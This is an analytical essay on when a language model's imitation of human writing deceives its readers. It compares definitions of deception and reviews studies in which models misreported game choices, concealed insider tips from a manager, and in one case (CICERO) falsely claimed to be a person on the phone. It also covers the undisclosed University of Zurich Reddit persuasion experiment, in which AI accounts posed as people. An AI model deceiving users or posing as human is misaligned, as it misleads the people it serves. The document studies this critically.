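# When a language model's imitation deceives and when its audience recognises it

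## Mimicry, pretence and deception: the distinctions needed

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by continuing text one word or fragment of a word at a time. Because it learns from what people have written, it can imitate the style of almost any writer or document, such as a tax lawyer, an agony aunt, a named novelist or the reference list of a medical journal. Readers don't always recognise the imitation. Someone who asks for a Shakespearean sonnet about a dishwasher knows that Shakespeare didn't write it, but a reader who finds health advice in a physician's tone, under a physician's name, may believe that a physician wrote it and act on it.

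An imitation that deceives its readers and one that they recognise may be equally skilful. The difference depends on what readers conclude from the text, what they could have known, and why the text looks as it does. Biologists who study animal signals, philosophers and, more recently, AI researchers have had to address similar questions. They do not all define "deception" the same way, and the choice of definition alone decides a surprising number of cases.

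### How a language model comes to imitate

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the public internet, and adjust the model until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as predicting what would probably follow a given stretch of text if the whole came from the same kind of material as the public internet. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives a simple example. If "jelly" usually follows "peanut butter and" in the training text, the model produces "jelly", and the longer phrase then makes "sandwich" likely. Earlier words also affect the prediction, so an enthusiastic opening leads to a different ending from a weary one. This training doesn't check whether a sentence is true,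 so the model can learn to repeat a common mistake just as it learns to repeat a fact.

A second stage, post-training, complicates this. Human raters score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. In some subjects the developer can also reward correct answers. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, explain why it matters what is rewarded. Rewarding the model for sounding human deepens the imitation, but rewarding it for correct answers gives its output an explanation other than likeness to human writing, and to that extent makes it less of a pure mimic. Letting the model use a calculator for sums has the same effect. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself, is at the opposite end of the scale from a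 pure mimic, because its training rewarded winning and gave no reward for resembling a human player.

Schwitzgebel judged in March 2026 that the humanlike output of chatbots still comes mostly from the first stage of training. This is probably truer of some outputs than others. A model's algebra may come largely from rewards for correct algebra, while its bedside manner may come almost entirely from imitating people. It therefore makes sense to assess mimicry one feature at a time rather than label a whole system a mimic.

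### The structure of mimicry

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober take their account of mimicry from evolutionary biology. Their lead example is the viceroy, whose wings resemble those of the monarch, a toxic butterfly that predators avoid. The monarch is the original. (Biologists call it the "model", which could be confused with a language model here.) The monarch's wing pattern is a surface feature, something others can readily observe, and it normally signals the monarch's toxicity, which is the indicated feature. The viceroy's similar pattern is also a surface feature. The predator is the audience, and it treats the pattern on a monarch as a sign of poison. The viceroy is a mimic because predators' reactions to the likeness, rather than its own chemistry, explain its colouring.

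Copying is mimicry only if someone's reaction explains it. A walker who crosses a stream on the same stones as the walker in front, to keep dry, is copying but not mimicking, because nobody's reaction explains the choice of stones. The thing copied must also indicate something beyond itself. Schwitzgebel and Pober imagine a person who holds up three fingers because somebody else has. This is plain imitation, unless three fingers are the sign of a club and the imitator wants the doorkeeper to let them in.

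The account also allows for imitation that fools nobody. "Not all mimicry is deceptive", Schwitzgebel writes, and he gives the example of a street mime who copies a depressed person's walk. The walk indicates low spirits in the depressed person, but the bystanders laugh, and none of them thinks that the mime is depressed. (In the paper with Pober, a clown does the same walk.) A parrot's owner does not mistake the bird's speech for a person's. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on reproduces a sound that, in people, indicates an intention to greet, and it can please the child whether or not the child thinks it has that intention. An earlier blog post by Schwitzgebel, *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024), describes the purposes of mimicry as "deceiving, delighting, or otherwise provoking" a reaction. We can call mimicry recognised when its audience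 does not infer the indicated feature from the surface feature. Another audience may not recognise the same mimicry, and a doctor who saw the mime's walk from a passing bus might well worry that the mime was depressed.

A mimic may actually have the feature that its appearance suggests. Viceroy butterflies may be toxic to some predators, and a parrot that copies its flock's call usually belongs to the flock. But once an observer knows that mimicry explains the surface feature, that feature alone no longer supports the usual conclusion, and the observer needs other evidence. Schwitzgebel borrows an old example from the theory of knowledge, in which a striped, horse-shaped animal in a zoo is good evidence of a zebra unless the keepers care only about delighting visitors and may have painted a mule.

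Language models roughly fit this structure. When ChatGPT answers that the capital of California is Sacramento, the original is the mass of human writing that gives the same answer, and a person who writes such a sentence normally knows the fact. The model's sentence resembles theirs because its designers wanted output that people could read as language. For a sentence that nobody has written before, one has to describe the likeness more abstractly, for instance as "text that reads like a summary of *Hamlet*". This description needs some care, because the same paragraph can have the surface features of competent English, of medical advice and of a letter from a particular clinic, and each indicates something different. A reader may correctly judge that the English is competent but wrongly believe that the clinic wrote the letter.

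Schwitzgebel and Pober developed this structure for an argument about consciousness. They conclude that humanlike text does not by itself justify the belief that a machine is conscious, but they do not claim that such a machine is not conscious. The structure applies just as well to the everyday question of whether a reader may infer a medical licence from a doctor's tone, an author from a style, or a published article from a well-formed reference. The everyday question is easier in one respect, because a reader can check a licence in a register, while researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in a machine.

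### Two definitions of deception

Intentional deception, in the ordinary sense, means purposely causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share, as when a dealer knowingly sells a forged painting as genuine. This definition applies without special difficulty to people, including those who build, deploy or prompt a language model. For the model itself to deceive in this sense, it must believe one thing, say another, and aim to give the reader a false belief.

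The main objection is that nobody has a dependable way to establish any of this. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, preferred a definition of deception without intent because intent is difficult to ascribe to existing systems and may remain so for later ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, looked for examples that researchers could confidently label as strategic deception, which are needed to check whether detectors of it work, and argued that the field still lacks them. They explain the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to influence its owner's beliefs, or it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. A single whine can't show which, just as a single transcript can't show whether a chatbot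 is strategically deceiving. Observing how the dog behaves with a visibly sceptical owner would help to tell.

Functional deception does without intentions. It means misleading an audience in a way that the resulting benefit explains, whether or not anything intends it. Kenton and colleagues take their version from a 2005 book on animal communication by Searcy and Nowicki. A signal is deceptive, on this definition, if:

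1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller;
2. the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and that would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not in fact the case.

The viceroy meets all three conditions, at least with a predator to which it is harmless. The predator registers the wing pattern. It then leaves the butterfly alone, which benefits the butterfly and would be sensible if the pattern meant poison. But the butterfly isn't poisonous to that predator. Kenton and colleagues made one change, counting the withholding of a signal as well. Searcy and Nowicki had left that out because researchers who study animal signals seldom expect the animals to cooperate, but people do expect cooperation from an AI system.

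Kenton and colleagues count an untrue statement as deception only if the system benefits from it, and otherwise call it a mistake. They find this distinction useful in practice because developers decide what counts as success in training and can try to remove the gains from misleading people, whereas mistakes have many causes, including chance. The definition does not depend on whether the receiver benefits, so white lies count as deceptive. They accept this because they think people should know when an AI system's statements are untrue, even if they are kindly meant.

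*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) uses nearly the same wording, taken from a 1986 text by Mitchell on animals, and cites a 2023 paper by Krstić for the functional approach. Its experiment gives an example of what evidence for functional deception can look like. A model chooses option A or B in a game and sends the other player a message, and the other player then chooses. In one version, Matching Pennies, one player wins only if the other loses, so a false message can help the sender. In other versions the players do best by coordinating, or every payoff is zero. Nobody told the models to deceive. All 18 of them, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to the Gemma 3 family, misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and in general they did so more often when it could benefit them. This difference matters because a system that was merely prone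 to error should err about as often whatever the payoffs. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the rates may differ today.

The main objection to functional definitions is that they are too broad. A stick insect's body misleads predators without the insect doing anything, so Smith and colleagues, who adapt a scale of animal deception by Mitchell and Thompson, place mimicry and camouflage at its lowest level. An opossum that plays dead ranks higher, and tactical deception, where an agent acts because of what someone else will come to think, ranks highest. Searcy and Nowicki's definition covers the whole scale. It excludes the street mime, since laughter is not a fitting response to real depression, but it includes a poker player's bluff, even though everybody at the table agreed to a game of bluffing. Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem with a companion definition of manipulation,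 which includes jokes that depend on a brief false belief and stories that play on the emotions. They suggest that some of these might be excluded if the system made clear that it was offering entertainment, but their definition of deception has no such exception.

"Benefit" also has more than one meaning. For Kenton and colleagues, it can mean success by the measure used in training, or by a goal inferred from the system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and Bergen mean success at following the instructions in the prompt. A false belief can bring one of these benefits without the others. Suppose a used-car firm gives a model a persona (a character to speak as) and instructs it to talk up the cars. A buyer's false belief then serves the instructions, but it doesn't improve a training score, because training is over. It also benefits the operator, the company or person that deploys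 the model and sets its instructions. In commercial cases, the operator's gain is usually the easiest to find out about.

### Role-play and pretence

Shanahan and colleagues propose describing chatbots without either of these vocabularies. Before a conversation starts, the operator supplies an opening text, hidden from the user, that sets a scene and describes a character, typically a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. The model then continues the dialogue as such a character plausibly would. Beliefs and intentions belong to the character, much as Othello's jealousy belongs to Othello rather than to the actor playing him. They acknowledge that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor prepares one part, whereas a language model maintains a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation proceeds.

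We can sort a chatbot's false statements into three kinds without attributing a mind to the machine. It may make something up. It may say something false "in good faith", as when a model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup plays a truthful assistant and names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. Or it may play a deceiver. These kinds produce different patterns of answers. When the same question is repeated, a model that is making things up gives widely varying answers, while a model with outdated information keeps giving the same wrong one. A model playing a dishonest car dealer has to fit its falsehoods to the customer. It misleads a buyer who knows only the car's mileage about its age, and a buyer who knows only its age about the mileage. An investigator can detect this by playing both buyers.

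Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a lie told in character can still cost somebody money, and that learning the agent was only playing a role would be "little consolation" to a person who has sent real money to a real account. Their paper concerns models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how further training affects the role-play description. Smith and colleagues say that when researchers place a model in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, and it lies, the researchers cannot tell whether it is attempting to deceive anybody or following an instruction to play a deceiver.

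Some of the confusion comes from treating role-play as pretence. Pretence is acting or speaking as if something were so, without asking the audience to believe it. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention a child who grabs an imaginary briefcase and announces that it is time to hurry to work. A parent who answers "don't miss your train" has joined in. This sort of pretence requires at least a tacit understanding between the parties. Role-play, as Shanahan and colleagues use the term, describes only how a model produces its output, not what the user believes. A model can play a doctor in identical words for a screenwriter who requested the scene and for a patient who thinks the page belongs to a clinic, but only the screenwriter is taking part in a pretence. Some writers suggest that people and their companion chatbots share a fiction, which would require the same understanding.

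Even a willing participant can stop treating the exchange as fiction. If the screenwriter asks whether the dose in the script would be safe for her own child, she is asking a sincere question, one asked to learn the truth rather than to continue the script. An answer in the fictional doctor's voice may look like the lines before it, but the understanding that made those lines harmless no longer applies.

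### Where a misleading strategy comes from

If a model plays a deceiver, someone or something gave it that role. In the September preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, argues that misleading output does not show that a deceptive strategy originated in the model. The argument starts from a machine that tosses two coins. The first decides whether the machine says it will trade on inside information, and the second decides whether it says it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, it says it will trade and keep quiet about it. Someone who read only one of those transcripts would think the machine was cheating, but the two tosses are independent and the user's beliefs affect neither.

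Shkolnikov then separates several mistakes an observer can make when inferring a motive from an output. One is to assume that a later report reveals an earlier hidden choice. Shanahan and colleagues had already noticed that a chatbot which claims to have "thought of" an object for a game of twenty questions may name a different object if the user regenerates its last reply. Shkolnikov tested this on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models were told to choose secretly from ten options and reply only that they were done, and their later answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt itself fixed the secret choice, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. A player who hears "it was number seven all along" may therefore form a false belief about the past, even though the model was not concealing a choice.

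Another mistake is to assume that every false answer is the one the model ranked highest. Programs that run language models usually pick each word partly at random. Given an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five, the models mostly ranked the true answer first. When the settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one answer in five was still false.

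Shkolnikov then considers a person who is given a misleading script and reads it aloud at the right moment. Listeners may well believe it, but the scriptwriter devised the strategy. A language model can get its scripts from the prompt or from the training text. We can't tell from its performance alone which source it used, much less conclude that it devised the strategy itself.

One result from the same experiments fits less well with the view that models merely follow scripts. In a simulated trading firm, a model had to tell a manager whether it had received non-public information before a trade. Its preference for concealing the tip was higher when the manager did not already know of it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.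 Even so, the answer depended on whether there was still somebody to mislead, which is the sort of sensitivity one would look for in functional deception. Another comparison supports the view that models follow scripts. Explicitly telling the models to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised concealment by about 48 and 24 points compared with giving them only a motive to conceal.

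Two models and one unreplicated preprint are weak evidence for claims about language models at large. The logical point that a misleading text could have many origins is sound and does not depend on them. But everything a language model is disposed to do derives from its training and its input, so no language model could pass a test that treats both as outside sources. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that settles the matter. People who want to know whether they can rely on a text can leave the question open. It matters more to anyone who wants to hold somebody responsible, because the script often traces back to a prompt that an operator wrote.

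### Is imitation of text deceptive in itself?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues take a much broader view in their survey *AI Deception* (2023). They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth, and they don't require the machine to have literal beliefs or goals. They list imitation, along with flattery and strategic lying, among the kinds of deception that language models have learned. Models that learn to mimic human text also repeat falsehoods in it, such as the notion that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis.

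The knuckle example involves real false beliefs and a systematic pattern, but it fails the "as a means" part of their own definition. During the first stage of training, the model improves its score by predicting the sentence about arthritis correctly, and the score would improve just as much if nobody read the sentence or every reader disbelieved it. The reader's false belief is a by-product, whereas in a poker bluff the opponent's false belief is what wins the pot. The knuckle claim is also an error by the standard of Kenton and colleagues, since a reader's belief in it does not improve the model's score.

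Park and colleagues also give a looser version of the definition, which covers false beliefs that result from a system's pursuing something other than truth. Imitation easily fits this version, but so does nearly every mistake such a system makes, because nearly all of them come from a process that optimises something other than truth. This is broader than Park and colleagues intend. They distinguish deception from accidental falsehoods and mention chatbots' confabulations as a separate problem, although the same training can produce both a made-up fact and a repeated popular misconception.

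Imitation can nevertheless become deceptive in the stricter sense, and post-training is a likely place for this to happen. If raters prefer answers with references because they take the references to be genuine, and seldom look them up, training will push the model towards text that looks sourced, partly because the raters' false belief is a means to higher ratings. Park and colleagues report that models gave more inaccurate answers to users who appeared less educated. This shows sensitivity to the audience but not any gain from misleading it, and a text predictor might behave this way simply because similar conversations in its training data followed the same pattern.

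The poem about the dishwasher is a counterexample of the opposite kind, because it is a thoroughly systematic imitation that gave the person who requested it no false belief. The claim that Park and colleagues make therefore fails for imitation in general, though it holds for imitation that training or an operator favours because somebody believes it. They might answer that such distinctions don't help a misinformed public. That is fair when the purpose is to count risks, but the distinctions are needed to separate a parody from a fraud.

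The knuckle case also shows that "reaction", in the account of mimicry, can mean either the audience's understanding or its error. Developers train on human text because people can understand the result, so the audience's understanding helps explain why the output looks human. This is enough for mimicry, but deception has a stronger requirement, that the audience's error help explain the resemblance.

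### One joke, two audiences

Suppose a woman wants to tease her sister, who owns a noisy terrier. She asks a chatbot for a spoof news report saying that the town council will fine owners of dogs that bark after nine in the evening. The chatbot writes one with a headline, a date, a two-sentence quote from a councillor and the even tone of a local paper. In a real report, these features indicate that a reporter spoke to the council. The sister sees the request above the report, enjoys the joke and infers nothing about the council. She recognises the report as mimicry, and between the sisters it is pretence.

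She then copies the report, without the request, into a neighbourhood group. A man with two beagles reads it, concludes that the council has voted, and pays for a trainer. The text is unchanged, but it has reached a second audience that nobody had in mind when the chatbot wrote it, and that audience now holds a false belief.

Whether anyone deceived him depends on what the people involved intended. If the sister wanted to alarm the group, she deceived it intentionally, using a text someone else had requested. If she never thought about how it would look, she was careless and he misunderstood. The chatbot's part is the same either way. It included a dateline and a councillor because the request called for a spoof, not because they would alarm him. The model did role-play a reporter, but that doesn't help him. The verdict would change if a website generated such reports by the hundred to make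 money from advertising to worried pet owners. The reports would then have datelines because readers who believe them click on them, which is functional deception even if no person reads the individual texts before publication.

We therefore can't say whether a text is deceptive without specifying an audience and a history. The example also shows why the position of a warning matters. The request was a kind of disclosure, since it told the sister what she was reading, but later readers received the text without it. Had the word "spoof" been in the headline, they would have seen it too, unless somebody had removed it.

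### What a surface feature is worth

How confident should the man with the beagles have been? Schwitzgebel and Pober observe that we normally assume things are what they appear to be, but that this assumption is no longer justified once we have good reason to suspect enough mimics. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly that can happen.

Let *r* be the reliability of a surface feature in originals: of all genuine local news reports, say, the proportion that are accurate. Let *q* be the share of the feature's appearances that come from mimics which lack the indicated feature, here the share of report-like texts in the man's feed that are inventions. A fraction 1 − *q* of what he sees is then genuine, a fraction *r* of that is accurate, and the inventions contribute nothing. The confidence that the surface feature warrants is

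*r*(1 − *q*).

With *r* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.4, the warranted confidence is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A reader who assumes that there are no mimics has a confidence of 0.95. He reads genuine reports correctly, so his excess confidence of 0.38 comes entirely from underestimating how many reports are imitations. At *q* = 0.05 his error would be small, since the warranted confidence would still be about 0.90. Once *q* passes roughly 0.47, a report that looks like this is more likely to mislead than to inform.

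The formula assumes that every mimic lacks the indicated feature, but some may have it. If half of the imitations in the example were accurate, the figure would rise from 0.57 to 0.77. Readers also rarely know *q*, which differs between settings and can rise without any visible sign, as may happen when text becomes easier to generate. Imitations also harm originals, because a reader who corrects for them will trust the real reporter less. Similarly, viceroy butterflies now outnumber monarchs in California, and Schwitzgebel and Pober note that the monarch's pattern protects a viceroy less when this is so.

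A gap between 0.95 and 0.57 measures how badly the audience can go wrong by reading in the ordinary way. It does not show whether the audience had any means of doing better, and it does not by itself make anyone a deceiver.

### What the definitions leave to be asked

These definitions differ on intention, whose benefit counts and where a strategy has to originate. But applying any of them to a particular case requires much the same further facts about the imitation and its audience.

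1. What does the audience infer? A doctor's tone may suggest a licence, or only some familiarity with medicine. The mime's bystanders infer nothing about his mood. One has to name the indicated feature, and evidence of what readers actually concluded is better than a guess at what they might have.

2. Is it false? A mimic can have the indicated feature. The adviser with the physician's manner may turn out to be a physician, and a reference that a model put together from fragments may happen to exist.

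3. Could this audience tell when it relied on the inference? The sister had the request in front of her and the man with the beagles did not. A correction that arrives after he has paid the trainer comes too late. Lawmakers face the same issue when, as in the European Union, a duty to inform people depends on what is obvious to them.

4. Does the false belief help explain why the output has this feature? It does for the website that lives on worried readers, and it does not for the spoof. Rewards in training, an operator's instructions and the money that follows from belief are all evidence on this point, and none of them requires a view about what the model intends.

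5. Did the audience agree to be kept uncertain? Poker players did, about one another's cards. Such agreements have limits, however. Park and colleagues describe a game of *Diplomacy*, in which players make and break alliances as a matter of course, where Meta's program CICERO went offline for ten minutes and afterwards told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. To sit down to *Diplomacy* is to accept lies about where the armies will move. It is much less clear that it includes lies about whether the other player is a person.

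## The Reddit experiment: invented people and an audience with no warning

People who post on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" (Δ) to any reply that makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich used language models to write such replies and posted them from accounts that passed as people. The forum's 3.8 million members had not agreed to this, and its rules prohibited bots and undisclosed AI content, which gave members a particular reason to assume that an unmarked reply came from a person.

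### How the experiment worked

The team's withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated procedure. A program screened new posts, dropped those that required knowledge of events after 2023, and randomly assigned each of the rest to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had generated from the person's last hundred contributions to Reddit. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

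The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went up after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content.

Counts of the comments differ. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) counted 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in an archive that moderators later released, although they say the experiment used 34 accounts. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments. The researchers' draft covers 1,061 posts, but they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

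The moderators' *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In one comment, an invented narrator called himself "a male survivor" of statutory rape, gave his age at the time and the woman's age, and said that her other victims had kept quiet.

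Many comments were much more ordinary. One defended the seasoning of Costco's roast chicken without claiming any identity. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the whole archive. By its labels, 42.9% of the comments made a first-person claim to some identity, 64.7% appealed to personal experience, and only 3.9% cited formal credentials. Appeals to experience were more common than identity claims partly because they can be made in passing, as when one account mentioned meeting construction workers who explained social issues better than political analysts do. Jaidka and Ahmed checked a hundred of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors, so the percentages are reasonable estimates, though not exact counts.

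### Why the persuasion figures are weak

Personalised replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with a human baseline of 3%. The researchers calculated that the personalised replies did better than about 99% of regular commenters, meaning people who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

No journal reviewed these results, and the comparison with people is doubtful. The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three AI conditions, but did not randomise whether a model or a person answered. The human baseline pools replies by people who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. It presumably includes many hurried replies, whereas each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates in a tournament. Comparing the models with regular commenters partly answers this objection, and the researchers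 report that adjusting for how quickly a reply appeared did not change the result. But they also excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had answered because those posts had since been deleted, and they do not report whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If people tend to delete posts when they lose interest in the discussion, excluding those posts raises the apparent success rate.

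The results also rest on only about 70 deltas, if the remaining 478 posts were divided evenly among the conditions. Personalised replies would then have received about two more deltas than generic ones, which is too small a difference to be real evidence that profiling the posters helped.

Members of the forum also asked how the researchers could know that the posters were human, since other people's bots might have been among those awarding deltas. Even a genuine delta is a public gesture that doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a later field experiment that assigned 3,160 people to one of three arrangements: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive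 conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. This suggests that success on a forum whose members invite counterarguments may not carry over to other settings. It doesn't refute the Zurich figures, because Kalla's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and had not asked anyone to change their minds.

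### The defence, the complaint and the sanctions

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. In their note, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. In a later comment, quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they maintained that the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks. They also argued that the work could help online communities protect themselves from people with worse motives.

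The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They objected to the invented identities, the profiling of posters, and the team's move from the "values based arguments" in its approved plan to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. They asked the university to apologise publicly, advise against publication and require the moderators' consent for any such study in future. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving unwitting participants. But the posters in those old discussions can't award a delta to a new reply, so that design answers a narrower question.

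The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before experiments. It had no legal power to stop publication and at first argued against doing so, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The university later said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, writing for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, called the experiment plainly unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in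 the Public Interest*.

### Two false beliefs

A reader of the survivor's comment could falsely believe that a person wrote it and that the writer had lived through the events in it. Either mistake can occur without the other. A human liar misleads readers only about the events, while a language model that passed on a real survivor's words without attribution might mislead them only about who was writing.

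They also support an argument in different ways. One of the comments defended school detention as a way to keep order in classrooms. Readers can judge that reason for themselves, whoever wrote it. But when a writer reports something that happened to him, his word is the evidence, so if he invented the event, he has given readers no evidence.

By the ordinary definition, the researchers intentionally deceived readers about authorship, because they knew that models had written the comments and designed the study so that readers would not know. They also knowingly let the invented histories through, since one of them read each comment before it went up. The histories would also be functional deception if replies with invented experiences won the tournaments because the judging model predicted that those experiences would move readers. Comparing the winning and losing replies could settle this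 by showing whether invented experiences were more common among the winners.

The experiment cannot show which of the two beliefs persuaded readers. The researchers varied what the models knew about the reader and what they had learned from, but the models could invent experiences in every condition. Jaidka and Ahmed also point out that no one can match the released comments to their conditions. About three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources and nearly two-thirds appealed to experience, so at least 39% combined both kinds of support.

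### Does an AI label make a text less persuasive?

Other researchers have tested how beliefs about authorship affect people by keeping the text or the chatbot the same and changing only what they tell people about it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave a third group no label. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). The results with the AI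 label and with no label were almost identical. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the finding. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, reached a similar result with conversations. Their 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced either as an AI or as an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two introductions. The test was imperfect because only 45% of those with an "expert" clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

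A newer experiment had a contrary result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 debated it with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when the researchers presented the chatbot as an AI, and by about 13 when they presented it as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The difference was 5.88 points (*d* = 0.30, a small to moderate effect) in an analysis of roughly 550 people, including a control group. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject is their own health, and that attitudes to chatbots may have worsened since the earlier experiment.

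Another possible explanation is that Ballot and colleagues left out 87 participants who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. Sceptical people may also be harder to persuade, so removing them from one side of the comparison could make the human label look more effective than it was. The researchers found no difference in age, education or initial belief between those they kept and those they removed, and the effect survived an adjustment for gender, but none of these measures scepticism. For arguments built on facts, then, the evidence suggests that an AI label has little average effect, with a possible exception for personal subjects such as health.

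There is much less evidence about texts whose effect depends on the writer having lived through something. Gallegos and colleagues used logical, evidence-based messages and expected an AI label to reduce persuasion more if the text sounded personal. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* gives this some support. Readers felt somewhat more empathy for personal stories by people than for stories by ChatGPT when they didn't know who had written them (*d* = 0.24), and the gap was much wider when they did (*d* = 0.60). Readers preferred a story that ChatGPT wrote to match their own over a human one, but only if they couldn't see who had written it.

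This is indirect evidence about Reddit, because empathy is different from persuasion, but it fits the results for fiction. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated the same short story about equally whether it carried a human author's name, an AI label or no author line, although they assumed that the AI had spent far less time on it. Readers of short fiction don't need to believe that the author lived through the events described. The survivor's comment relied on that belief, and an AI label would have removed the reason for it.

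### Why a missing label still does harm

Even if labelling comments as AI-written made no difference to persuasion, it would have let readers on r/ChangeMyView choose whether to engage with them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) acknowledge in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that an experiment which requires people to keep chatting can't measure how many would have declined to start. Members of r/ChangeMyView, which describes itself as "a decidedly human space", might well have declined.

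Readers also draw conclusions from a missing label, and those conclusions depend on where they are reading. In Bai, Voelkel and colleagues' *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), about 94% of those who read unlabelled AI messages thought a human had written them, but only one of the seven answers on offer mentioned AI. In the unlabelled group in Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% thought the author was human, 31% thought it was an AI and the rest were unsure. Readers on a forum that bans undisclosed AI had better grounds than either group for assuming a human author. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research that found a related effect, in which people find unmarked items more credible when other items carry a warning. People also seem to dislike not knowing the source. Participants in *Label Over Logic?*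 (2026) ranked "no disclosure" last among the possible sources of a comment, below comments with an AI label.

The Zurich team's own evidence shows that readers had little protection. The researchers reported that nobody on the forum ever suggested that AI had written their comments. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, 404 Media reported, but this did not alert readers to the replies they had already seen.

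An AI label may also leave out the purpose of a message, and knowing that purpose can matter more than knowing that the message came from a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label, but by only 6.3 when the notice also gave the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, including the instruction to hide that aim. The experiment doesn't test the effect of mistaking a chatbot for a human, because 98–99% of participants in every group, even the one without a label, knew they were talking to a chatbot.

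Members of r/ChangeMyView knew that a reply was meant to change their minds, since the rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. They didn't know that a research team might have inferred their ethnicity and politics from old comments, or that a model had picked the reply from 16 attempts. They wouldn't have learned either fact from a label reading only "AI-generated".

### Would disclosure have ruined the study?

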